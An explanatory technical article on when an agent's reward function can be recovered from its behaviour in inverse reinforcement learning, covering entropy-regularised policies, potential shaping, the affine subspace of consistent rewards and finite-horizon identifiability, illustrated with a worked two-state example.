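# When an agent's true objective can be recovered from its behaviour: linear-algebraic conditions in inverse reinforcement learning

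## What does it mean to recover an agent's objective from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a field of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, the observer has the behaviour but not the reward function. Biologists have used the method to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach machines tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) adds the examples of workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments. In each case, the observer has a log of decisions that does not include the rewards behind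 them.

The main difficulty is that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function "partially identifiable" in such cases, meaning that the behaviour rules out many candidates but leaves several possible.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of recovering an agent's objective to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998 and noted that it is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement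 learning*. They used a set of linear inequalities to characterise all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Economists had by then worked on nearly the same problem under another name. For years afterwards, most machine learning researchers accepted the ambiguity and looked for sensible rules for choosing one reward. Researchers working on identifiability instead study how large the set of candidate rewards is and what would shrink it.

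### The agent and its environment

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It has n states, m actions, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" refers to the fact that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. In the basic version the process never ends, and the agent's objective is the expected value of the discounted sum

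r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one received now. Some authors, including Skalse and Abate, let the reward depend on the next state too. This makes no difference in a single environment, because averaging over the possible next states gives an r(s,a) with the same consequences, but it starts to matter once the transition probabilities change.

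A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) with which the agent takes action a in state s. The value v(s) of a state is the discounted sum the agent can expect when it starts there, and the value of an action in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), summing over next states s'.

Take an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action a keeps the agent where it is, and action b moves it to the other state. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whichever action the agent takes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move to state 1 and stay there. Under this policy, starting from state 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting from state 0 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the first step earns no reward.

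### Agents that keep some randomness

An agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards has no need to randomise, so its policy shows which action is best in each state but not how much better it is than the others. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes this limitation for deterministic policies. In the two-state example, the agent would behave identically if the reward in state 1 were 100 instead of 1. When several actions tie for best, there is more than one optimal policy.

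Most work on identifiability therefore studies an entropy-regularised agent. At every step, this agent receives the reward plus a bonus λH(π(·|s)), where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice of action in state s. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and is highest, at log m, when all m actions are equally likely. The weight λ > 0 sets how strongly the bonus favours unpredictable choices.

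The form of the optimal policy follows in a few lines. Suppose the agent knows the value of every state it might reach next. Then Q(s,a) is a fixed number for each action, and in state s the agent has only to pick probabilities that maximise

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)), summing over actions.

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a)/λ plus a term common to all actions. The probabilities are thus proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting them back into the expression gives its maximum, which is the value of the state:

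v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over actions.

Together with the definition of Q, this is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q(s,a) on the right-hand side. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a smooth substitute for that maximum, never below it and never more than λ log m above it. Dividing exp(Q(s,a)/λ) by its sum over actions then gives the policy as

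π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

The equation defines v in terms of itself, so we need to check that it has exactly one solution. Kang does this by treating the right-hand side as an update rule. If two guesses at Q differ by at most d everywhere, the log-sum-exp terms computed from them also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γd. Repeated updates from any starting point therefore converge to the same solution, so a given reward function has exactly one optimal policy.

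For the two-state example with λ = 1, the solution is v(0) ≈ 12.41 and v(1) ≈ 13.41. These are higher than the earlier values of 9 and 10 because they include the entropy bonus.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q(s,a) | π(a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | 0 | 11.17 | 0.289 |
| 0 | b | 1 | 0 | 12.07 | 0.711 |
| 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 13.07 | 0.711 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 1 | 12.17 | 0.289 |

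From either state, the agent heads for state 1 about 71% of the time. Raising λ moves these probabilities towards one half, and lowering it towards zero moves the probability of taking the best action towards one.

Besides uniqueness, researchers give a behavioural reason for the assumption. People make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, which is roughly what the exponential formula describes. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. A perfect planner might take the second route, but someone who knows that they sometimes miss trains may prefer the direct one. An entropy bonus partly captures this preference for plans that survive errors. The assumption is still a crude model of human choice, and Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human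 data and data simulated from such models.

### The question with perfect data

An observer who watches long enough can learn the policy by counting. The share of visits to state s in which the agent takes action a converges to π(a|s), and the same kind of count gives the transition probabilities. Because of the entropy bonus, the agent takes every action with positive probability, so it will eventually try every action in every state, provided that every state can be reached from every other.

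Cao and colleagues use this to separate the statistical problem of estimating a policy from the inverse problem of recovering the reward r from that policy. They suppose that the observer knows γ, λ, and the exact values of π(a|s) and P(s'|s,a) for every state and action, and they ask whether the observer can then work out r, the only unknown.

If two reward functions lead to the same policy in the same environment, they generate data with the same distribution, so no method can tell them apart from those data, however large the sample. The two-state example has such a pair. An agent with no preference between the states could instead receive 0.9 for taking b in state 0 or a in state 1, and nothing otherwise. The two states then have equal value, so future rewards do not affect the choice between actions. In each state the preferred action is worth 0.9 more than the other, and the agent takes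 it with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.711. The difference is also 0.9 under the true reward, but there it comes entirely from the discounted difference in value between the two next states. We can therefore recover the difference from the policy, but not how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from expected future reward.

### Recovery up to a constant

Since the data cannot always single out one reward function, researchers try to identify the reward up to an equivalence class, a set of reward functions that count as the same for some purpose. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if a given object computed from them is identical. If that object is the policy, all reward functions that yield the observed policy belong to one class, and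 observing the policy cannot distinguish between them. A reward is identifiable up to some other notion of equivalence if any two rewards with the same policy are also equivalent in that other sense. Identifying the reward up to a finer equivalence means learning more about it from the behaviour.

When nothing restricts the form of the reward, the strictest available notion of recovery treats two reward functions as the same only if they differ by a constant added everywhere. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) call an environment strongly identifiable when any two rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by such a constant. A more common term is "identifiable up to a constant".

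The constant can never be recovered from behaviour. Adding c to every reward raises every state's value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). Every Q(s,a) rises by the same amount, so the difference Q(s,a) − v(s), which alone determines the policy, does not change. In the two-state example, an extra 5 per step raises all values by 50 and changes no choice. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this constant as background reward that the agent gets regardless of what it does. They call the resulting ambiguity representational and consider it superficial, since two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment represent the same incentives. They want to remove experimental ambiguity, which exists only because the observer has not yet seen the agent in an environment that would distinguish two candidate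 rewards, as is the case for the pair in the two-state example.

Amin and Singh also count the scale of the reward as a representational ambiguity, because a perfect maximiser acts the same whether its rewards are in dollars or cents. The behaviour of an entropy-regularised agent does reveal the scale if λ is known. In the two-state example, doubling the true reward raises the probability of heading for state 1 from 0.711 to 0.858. If λ were unknown, behaviour would not reveal the scale, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged.

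### When the true reward matters

For some purposes, any reward that fits the behaviour is enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that may never recover the expert's unknown reward, but whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward. If the aim is to copy a driver on the roads where the driver was recorded, it doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards is the true one, because they all lead to the same driving.

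Choosing the wrong reward does harm when the environment changes. If the two actions in the two-state example swap effects, so that a moves the agent and b keeps it in place, an agent that values state 1 adapts and still heads there 71% of the time. An agent that likes particular moves keeps favouring b in state 0 and a in state 1, and now ends up in state 1 after only 29% of its steps. An observer who attributed the second reward to the first agent would have predicted its original behaviour perfectly, but would now predict 29% instead of 71%. Copying the old action probabilities would give the same wrong forecast. A reward is supposed to improve on a copied policy because it can carry over to new environments, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that a reward learned in one environment has this advantage only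 partly. For entropy-regularised agents, according to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a learned reward generalises to all sufficiently similar transition laws only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues connect this to a 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas. People adjust their decisions when regulations change, so a forecaster needs to know people's objectives, because a model fitted to their old decisions is a poor guide to the effects of a new rule.

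Interpreting an agent's behaviour depends just as much on which objective is recovered. "It wants to be in state 1" and "it likes these two moves" are different accounts of an agent's motives, and a psychologist studying a mouse in a maze would care which is right even if the maze never changed. Skalse and Abate likewise say that whether the inferred preferences are the real ones matters for understanding an agent but not for imitating it.

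### The linear algebra

Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, the unknowns r and v are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so the inverse problem is a system of linear equations even though the model contains exponentials.

Suppose an observer wants two numbers, x and y, and can measure only x − y and y − x. The matrix for these measurements is

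A = [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ],

with a semicolon between its rows. The image of A is the set of results it can produce, here the pairs of the form (d, −d). Its rank is the dimension of the image, which is 1, because the second measurement repeats the first with the sign reversed. The null space is the set of inputs that A sends to zero. Here it consists of the pairs (c, c), so adding the same number to x and y leaves no trace in the measurements. Rank and null-space dimension always add up to the number of unknowns, in this case 1 + 1 = 2. If the measured result is (0.9, −0.9), the solutions are (0.9, 0) + (c, c) for every c. They form a line parallel to the null space that does not pass through the origin. A null space shifted in this way is called an affine subspace.

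For a Markov decision process the lists are longer. The reward becomes a vector with nm entries, one for each state-action pair. In the two-state example, with the pairs in the order (0,a), (1,a), (0,b), (1,b), the true reward is (0, 1, 0, 1). The transition probabilities form a matrix P with nm rows and n columns, in which each row gives the chances of landing in each state after one state-action pair. A second matrix of the same size, E, copies a function of the state to every action, so that Ev lists v(0), v(1), v(0), v(1). Shehab and colleagues use both matrices, and with them the whole system fits on one line:

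λ log π = r + γPv − Ev.

This is a system of nm equations in nm + n unknowns, or four equations in six unknowns for the two-state example. The rewards that solve it form an affine subspace whose directions are the vectors Ev − γPv. Identifying the reward up to a constant requires enough further equations that the only direction left is the vector whose entries are all equal.

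## Which objectives explain one fully known policy?

An observer who knows the policy π can choose any numbers for the state values v, put them into the system λ log π = r + γPv − Ev and solve for the reward:

r = λ log π + Ev − γPv.

This does not yet show that r explains the behaviour. In the system, v stands for the value function of r. An observer who chooses v freely must still show that v is the value function of the resulting reward and that an agent with that reward would follow π. Cao and colleagues proved that both always hold.

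### Any value function fits

Their theorem starts from a policy π that gives every action positive probability, a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1, and an arbitrary function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function for which an entropy-regularised agent has the optimal policy π and the value function v:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), summing over next states s'.

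Behaviour therefore does not restrict the value function. For any values an observer assigns to the states, however implausible, one reward makes them correct. But an observer who learned the agent's value function from another source would know the reward completely.

If a reward r leads to the policy π and the value function v, the policy formula holds, and solving it for r gives the expression above, so no other reward can lead to both. Proving that this reward does lead to π and v is harder.

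Let V be the true value function for the reward r. Substituting r into the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) exp((γ/λ) Σ P(s'|s,a)(V(s') − v(s'))),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the discrepancy between the true and the made-up values. The equation becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s'|s,a) g(s')).

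Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that g is zero. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of the exponentials of several numbers is at least the exponential of the numbers' average.

- In the state where g is smallest, the left side is exp(min g). By Jensen's inequality, the right side is at least exp(γ × an average of g), and an average of g cannot be below min g. Hence min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ < 1, min g cannot be negative.
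- In the state where g is largest, the left side is exp(max g). Jensen's inequality, applied to the average over next states, shows that the right side is at most an average of the numbers exp(γg(s')), and so at most exp(γ max g). Hence max g ≤ γ max g, and max g cannot be positive.

So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy formula gives back π. The proof depends on discounting, because with γ = 1 both inequalities would hold for any g, and adding a constant to v would not change r.

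A shorter proof uses the fact that the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. If we substitute v into the equation, each term exp(Q(s,a)/λ) becomes π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities sum to one, so the right-hand side equals v(s), and v is therefore the only solution.

Skalse and colleagues derive the same set of rewards from the softmax formula, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The probabilities in a state stay the same only if every Q(s,a) in that state changes by the same amount, B(s). The value of the state then also changes by B(s), so the reward must change by B(s) minus the discounted average of B(s') over next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on models of repeated choice.

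### Counting what stays hidden

A reward function consists of nm numbers. The policy also has nm entries, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so it supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers. The difference is

nm − n(m − 1) = n,

which Cao and colleagues identify with the n values v(s). In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy fixes 300 of the 400 dimensions of the reward and leaves 100 free. With more actions, the hidden share 1/m shrinks, but the number of hidden dimensions stays at n.

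For the count to be exact, different choices of v must give different rewards. If two choices with difference w gave the same reward, then Ew = γPw, so in every state w(s) would equal γ times an average of w. In the state where |w| is largest, this is possible only if w is zero. The matrix E − γP therefore has full rank n. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a quantitative version that also covers continuous states. If we weight states and actions by how often the expert visits them, the change in the reward is at least 1 − γ times as large as the change in v.

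One of the n dimensions is the harmless constant, so a wrong reward can misrepresent what the agent wants in the other n − 1. This count assumes the observer knows the policy in every state. If the agent can never reach some state, its trajectories contain no information about the rewards there, and Skalse and colleagues add all of those rewards to the ambiguity.

### A shifted subspace

Let U be the set of all vectors Ev − γPv, which is the image of the matrix E − γP. The rewards that explain the policy then form the affine subspace

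λ log π + U.

Any two rewards in the set differ by an element of U, so any of them can serve as the starting point. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) writes the set as r + U, where r is the expert's true reward.

The policy and the entropy weight λ affect only the position of this subspace. Its directions depend only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so before seeing the agent act, an observer can work out which differences between objectives its behaviour won't reveal. Two agents with opposite aims in the same environment leave the same ambiguity. Replacing entropy with certain other regularisers changes the starting point λ log π but not U.

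Cao and colleagues demonstrate the ambiguity in a simulation. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, chose a random true reward, and computed the optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They then gave an optimisation routine the exact policy and transition probabilities, and ran it from six random starting points to find a reward and a value function that would reproduce the policy. The policy under the learned reward differed from the true policy by amounts on the order of 0.0001, but the learned reward was wrong. Sampling error cannot be the cause, because the inputs were exact. The theorem explains the result, because it shows that the perfect solutions form a ten-dimensional set, and the fitting error is zero on all of it. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the observed actions have the same problem. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just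 Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), their objective is flat along an affine subspace, so they need an additional rule to select one reward.

### Potential shaping

The elements of U were already familiar to researchers who design rewards. Designers often add extra reward to help an agent learn faster, such as a bonus for each step towards a goal. But if steps away from the goal carry no penalty, the agent may get more reward by going back and forth than by reaching it.

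Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s'. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

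Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything except the starting term cancels. The total added reward is therefore the same whatever the agent does, and the agent gains nothing extra by going back and forth. Averaging the addition over next states and setting Φ = −v gives v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), which is an entry of Ev − γPv, so researchers call U the subspace of potential shaping transformations.

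Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes certain to preserve optimal policies when the designer knows nothing else about the environment. Cao and colleagues point out that, in one known environment, other changes to the reward can also leave a policy optimal. In the two-state example, a perfect maximiser behaves the same whether the reward in state 1 is 1 or 100, and no shaping term turns one of these rewards into the other. For an entropy-regularised agent with known λ, however, the rewards that fit its policy differ only by shaping.

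The same fact has a geometric form. The occupancy measure μ of a policy lists, for each state-action pair, the discounted share of time that the agent spends there. Its entries sum to one, and the expected discounted reward is the inner product ⟨r, μ⟩ divided by 1 − γ. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere: either the agent starts there or it arrives from another state-action pair. If ν₀ lists the probabilities of starting in each state, this bookkeeping reads

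(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀.

Now add u = (E − γP)v to the reward. Every policy's score ⟨r, μ⟩ then changes by

⟨u, μ⟩ = ⟨v, (E − γP)ᵀμ⟩ = (1 − γ)⟨v, ν₀⟩.

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. Therefore ⟨u, μ − μ'⟩ = 0 for any two policies with occupancy measures μ and μ', so U is perpendicular to every difference between occupancy measures. Adding u to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. This still holds with the entropy bonus, which depends on the policy and not on the reward.

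If the agent can reach every state, these differences span all nm − n dimensions perpendicular to U. Any reward change that lies outside U therefore alters the comparison between some pair of policies.

### The two-state example

For the two-state example, with the pairs in the order (0,a), (1,a), (0,b), (1,b),

E − γP = [ 0.1 0 ; 0 0.1 ; 1 −0.9 ; −0.9 1 ].

Raising v(0) by 1 adds the left column, (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9), to the reward. Raising v(1) by 1 adds the right column, (0, 0.1, −0.9, 1). The columns sum to 0.1 in every entry, which is the harmless constant. Apart from that constant, the rewards that explain the policy form a line through the true reward:

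(0, 1, 0, 1) + t × (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9), for any number t.

The direction of this line, (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9), is perpendicular to the difference between two occupancy measures. An agent that starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there has the occupancy measure (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). An agent that never leaves state 0 has (1, 0, 0, 0). The difference is (−1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), and its inner product with the line's direction is −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.

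Setting t = 1 gives the reward (0.1, 1, 1, 0.1), which is 1 for taking b in state 0 or a in state 1, and 0.1 otherwise. This is the reward for moves from the earlier comparison, with 0.1 added to every entry.

The table gives more points on the line. Its last two columns show the probability that the agent heads for state 1 in the original environment and in the swapped one, where the two actions exchange effects. In each environment, this probability is the same from either state.

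| t | Reward for (0,a), (1,a), (0,b), (1,b) | v(0) | v(1) | Original environment | Swapped environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1, 1, −1, 1.9 | 11.41 | 13.41 | 0.711 | 0.937 |
| 0 (true) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 12.41 | 13.41 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 0.05, 1, 0.5, 0.55 | 12.91 | 13.41 | 0.711 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.2, 1, 2, −0.8 | 14.41 | 13.41 | 0.711 | 0.063 |

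At t = 2, the agent values state 0 more than state 1, but it leaves state 0 about 71% of the time because leaving gives a reward of 2.

The rows for t = 0 and t = 1 are the two agents compared earlier. For any t, the log-odds of heading for state 1 after the swap are 0.9 − 1.8t. Every t explains the original behaviour perfectly, so an observer can choose t to predict any probability strictly between 0 and 1 of heading for state 1 after the swap.

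This happens because U depends on the transition probabilities. In the swapped environment, raising v(0) by 1 adds (1, −0.9, 0.1, 0) to the reward, and no choice of v produces (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9). A reward change that leaves behaviour the same in one environment can therefore alter it in another, which is also why watching the agent in a second environment can help narrow down its reward.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

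This example is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues that potential shaping is safe in every environment, because they attach the extra reward to the transition from s to s'. In the two-state example, this means an extra 0.1 for remaining in state 0, 1 for going from state 0 to state 1, and −0.9 for going back. An agent with these extras still heads for state 1 about 71% of the time after the swap, because the extras follow the transitions. The vector (0.1, 1, 1, 0.1) fails after the swap because it attaches the same amounts to the actions that used to cause those transitions. In the original environment each action has only one outcome, so an observer cannot tell which version the agent has.

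Skalse and colleagues let the reward R(s,a,s') depend on the next state, which adds a further ambiguity. Only the average of R(s,a,s') over next states affects the policy, so a change to R that averages to zero for every state-action pair leaves the policy the same. They call such a change S'-redistribution, and prove that the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

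Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of 2 for x and 0 for y, because both average 1. If the chance of x later rises to 90%, the average under the first reward remains 1, but the average under the second becomes 1.8. Rewards for transitions that never occur can take any value, because they have zero weight in the average.

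The ambiguity is much larger when the reward also depends on the next state. Such a reward has n²m entries, but the policy still provides only n(m − 1) independent numbers. In the two-state example, the policy fixes 2 of 8 dimensions and leaves 6 free. When the reward depends only on the state and action, the policy fixes 2 of 4 and leaves 2 free.

A reward inferred from behaviour in one environment can be badly wrong in another. Skalse and colleagues consider any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target numbers L(s,a). They show that some reward is indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment but has exactly the averages L(s,a) in the second, for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ. This is possible because two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent vectors, so we can choose the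 rewards for the outcomes to have one prescribed average under the first distribution and another under the second. In the swapped environment, the transition probabilities change for all four state-action pairs, so the original behaviour gives no information about the average rewards there.

The theorem shows that such misleading rewards exist, but a learning algorithm may not return one. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards might do much better, though because of that preference rather than the data. Skalse and colleagues note that the result also depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state. If the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution disappears and only U remains.

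### What maximum-entropy algorithms pick

An algorithm that returns a single reward has to choose it from this set, explicitly or implicitly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, models the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this with the trajectories of an entropy-regularised agent, and read the model as implicitly assuming that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r(s,a)). This matches the policy formula when λ = 1 and the value function is the same in every state. The agent is then effectively myopic, because its future prospects are equal wherever it goes and only immediate rewards affect its choices.

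They find the same choice in a variant of guided cost learning, a later algorithm from this family. When its reward can change over time, the best-fitting reward is the value of the action minus the value of the state, plus a constant. This equals the true reward only if the value function does not vary between states.

The member of λ log π + U with a constant value function is λ log π plus a constant. In the two-state example, λ log π is (−1.24, −0.34, −0.34, −1.24), and adding 1.34 gives (0.1, 1, 1, 0.1). The implicit choice is therefore the reward that favours moving and predicts the wrong destination in the swapped environment.

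Not every maximum-entropy algorithm makes this choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the min-max formulation, which looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable score. With perfect data, adding an element of U raises the expert's score and the best achievable score equally, so the criterion does not favour any member of the set. The reward returned then depends on which rewards the algorithm may consider and on the details of the search. If it may consider only rewards of the form λ log p, for policies p in some class, the value function is zero and the problem is equivalent to fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, so the reward contains no information beyond the fitted policy.

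Belomestny and colleagues explicitly choose the reward in the set with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. They present this rule as a convention, not as a way to find the true reward. It gives statisticians a single well-defined quantity to estimate. In the two-state example, their rule selects t ≈ 0.55. An agent with that reward would head for state 1 about 48% of the time in the swapped environment, compared with 71% for an agent with the true reward.

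## When is behaviour in a single task of fixed length enough?

The results so far concern an agent whose task never ends. Such an agent faces the same problem every time it enters a given state, so its policy never changes. An observer who watches for longer only measures the same action probabilities more precisely. An agent that knows when its task will end changes its behaviour as the end approaches, because it has less future to plan for. If its reward function stays the same throughout, these changes give the observer new information about that function.

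### A known end date

Suppose the agent makes T decisions, at times 0, 1, …, T − 1, and receives nothing afterwards. The number T is the horizon. The policy π_t and the value function V_t now depend on time, and the policy formula becomes

λ log π_t(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') − V_t(s), with V_T = 0.

Each time step adds nm equations but only n new unknowns, the values V_t(s), because r is the same in all of them. At the last decision there is no future left, and the equation shrinks to

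λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) = r(s,a) − V_{T−1}(s).

The last decision therefore shows the difference in immediate reward between actions in the same state. One number per state remains unknown and has to come from the earlier decisions.

In the two-state example, all the rewards (0, 1, 0, 1) + t × (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9) lead to the same policy if the task never ends. With a fixed horizon, agents with these rewards still head for state 1 about 71% of the time at every decision except the last, where the log-odds of heading for state 1 are 0.9t. At that decision, an agent that values state 1 (t = 0) chooses at random because it no longer matters where it lands, while an agent that likes particular moves (t = 1) still heads for state 1 about 71% of the time. Two decisions starting from state 0 are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

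An observer who misses the last decision learns nothing about t in this example. Economists make a related distinction between "long panels" of data, which include the final period, and "short panels", which do not (discussed in Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) also uses choice probabilities that vary over time in a task with an end date, and recovers rewards, discounting and present bias from them.

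Cao and colleagues point out that one long recording is no longer enough, because the observer must estimate a separate policy for each time step, which requires many runs of the same task.

### What whole trajectories reveal

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) introduced two standards for recovering a reward. An environment is weakly identifiable if, whenever two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the total discounted rewards they give to a feasible trajectory differ by an amount that depends only on the starting state. Strong identifiability is stricter and requires that the reward itself can be recovered up to a constant. Under weak identifiability, an observer learns how much the agent prefers one complete course of action to another, but perhaps not which steps account for the preference.

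Kim and colleagues proved that an environment with deterministic transitions and a single starting state is always weakly identifiable. The reason is the cancellation that makes potential shaping harmless. When each action has only one possible next state, the policy formula along a trajectory reads

λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + γV_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t).

If we multiply each equation by γᵗ and add them up, every value except the first cancels:

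λ Σ γᵗ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) − V_0(s_0).

The observer knows the left-hand side, and V_0(s_0) is the same for all trajectories from s_0, so the observer knows the total reward of each one up to a shared constant. Kim and colleagues reach this result through trajectory probabilities. They set λ = 1 and leave the entropy bonus undiscounted, which makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

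With random transitions, the cancellation is incomplete. Take two rewards that lead to the same policy, and let w_t be the difference between their value functions. The difference between their totals along a trajectory is then

w_0(s_0) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ (w_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Σ P(s'|s_t,a_t) w_{t+1}(s')).

Each term in the outer sum compares the state the agent reached with the average over the states it might have reached. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) derive the undiscounted version of this decomposition and show that the extra terms average to zero, and that they vanish when transitions are deterministic. Since the agent's behaviour depends only on averages, two rewards can lead to the same behaviour but differ in how much more reward they give a lucky trajectory than an unlucky one.

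Kim and colleagues give an extreme case, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Suppose one state is worth 10 more than the others, whatever the agent does there. The agent cannot influence where it goes next, so it picks its actions uniformly at random, just as it would if all states were worth the same. Trajectories through the better state still have a higher total reward, so the maximum-entropy model of trajectories makes them more likely than the agent can make them. Many researchers had applied this model to random environments, where this case shows it can fail.

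### From trajectories to single actions

In a deterministic environment, the remaining task is to work out the reward of each state-action pair from the totals. Without discounting, this is a linear system. Its matrix has one row for each feasible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair, and the entries count how often the trajectory visits the pair. For a single starting state, Kim and colleagues show that a weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank nm. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 0 and makes two decisions has four feasible trajectories. With the pairs in the usual order (0,a), (1,a), (0,b), (1,b), the matrix is

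[ 2 0 0 0 ; 1 0 1 0 ; 0 1 1 0 ; 0 0 1 1 ].

Its rank is 4, so the totals determine all four rewards.

The number of trajectories grows quickly with the horizon, so Kim and colleagues looked for a condition that is easier to check. They draw a graph with a vertex for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can directly follow another. The graph is coverable if, from some possible first pair, the agent can reach every pair in exactly T₀ steps, where T₀ is the same for every pair. If the environment is weakly identifiable and its graph is coverable, then 2T₀ + 1 decisions are enough for strong identifiability. If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any pair to any other, then coverability is also necessary, and no horizon is long enough without it.

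For strongly connected graphs, coverability is the same as aperiodicity, which means that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A 1977 algorithm by Eric Denardo checks this in time proportional to the number of arrows. When the graph is not strongly connected, coverability is still sufficient but no longer necessary, and Kim and colleagues left the exact condition open.

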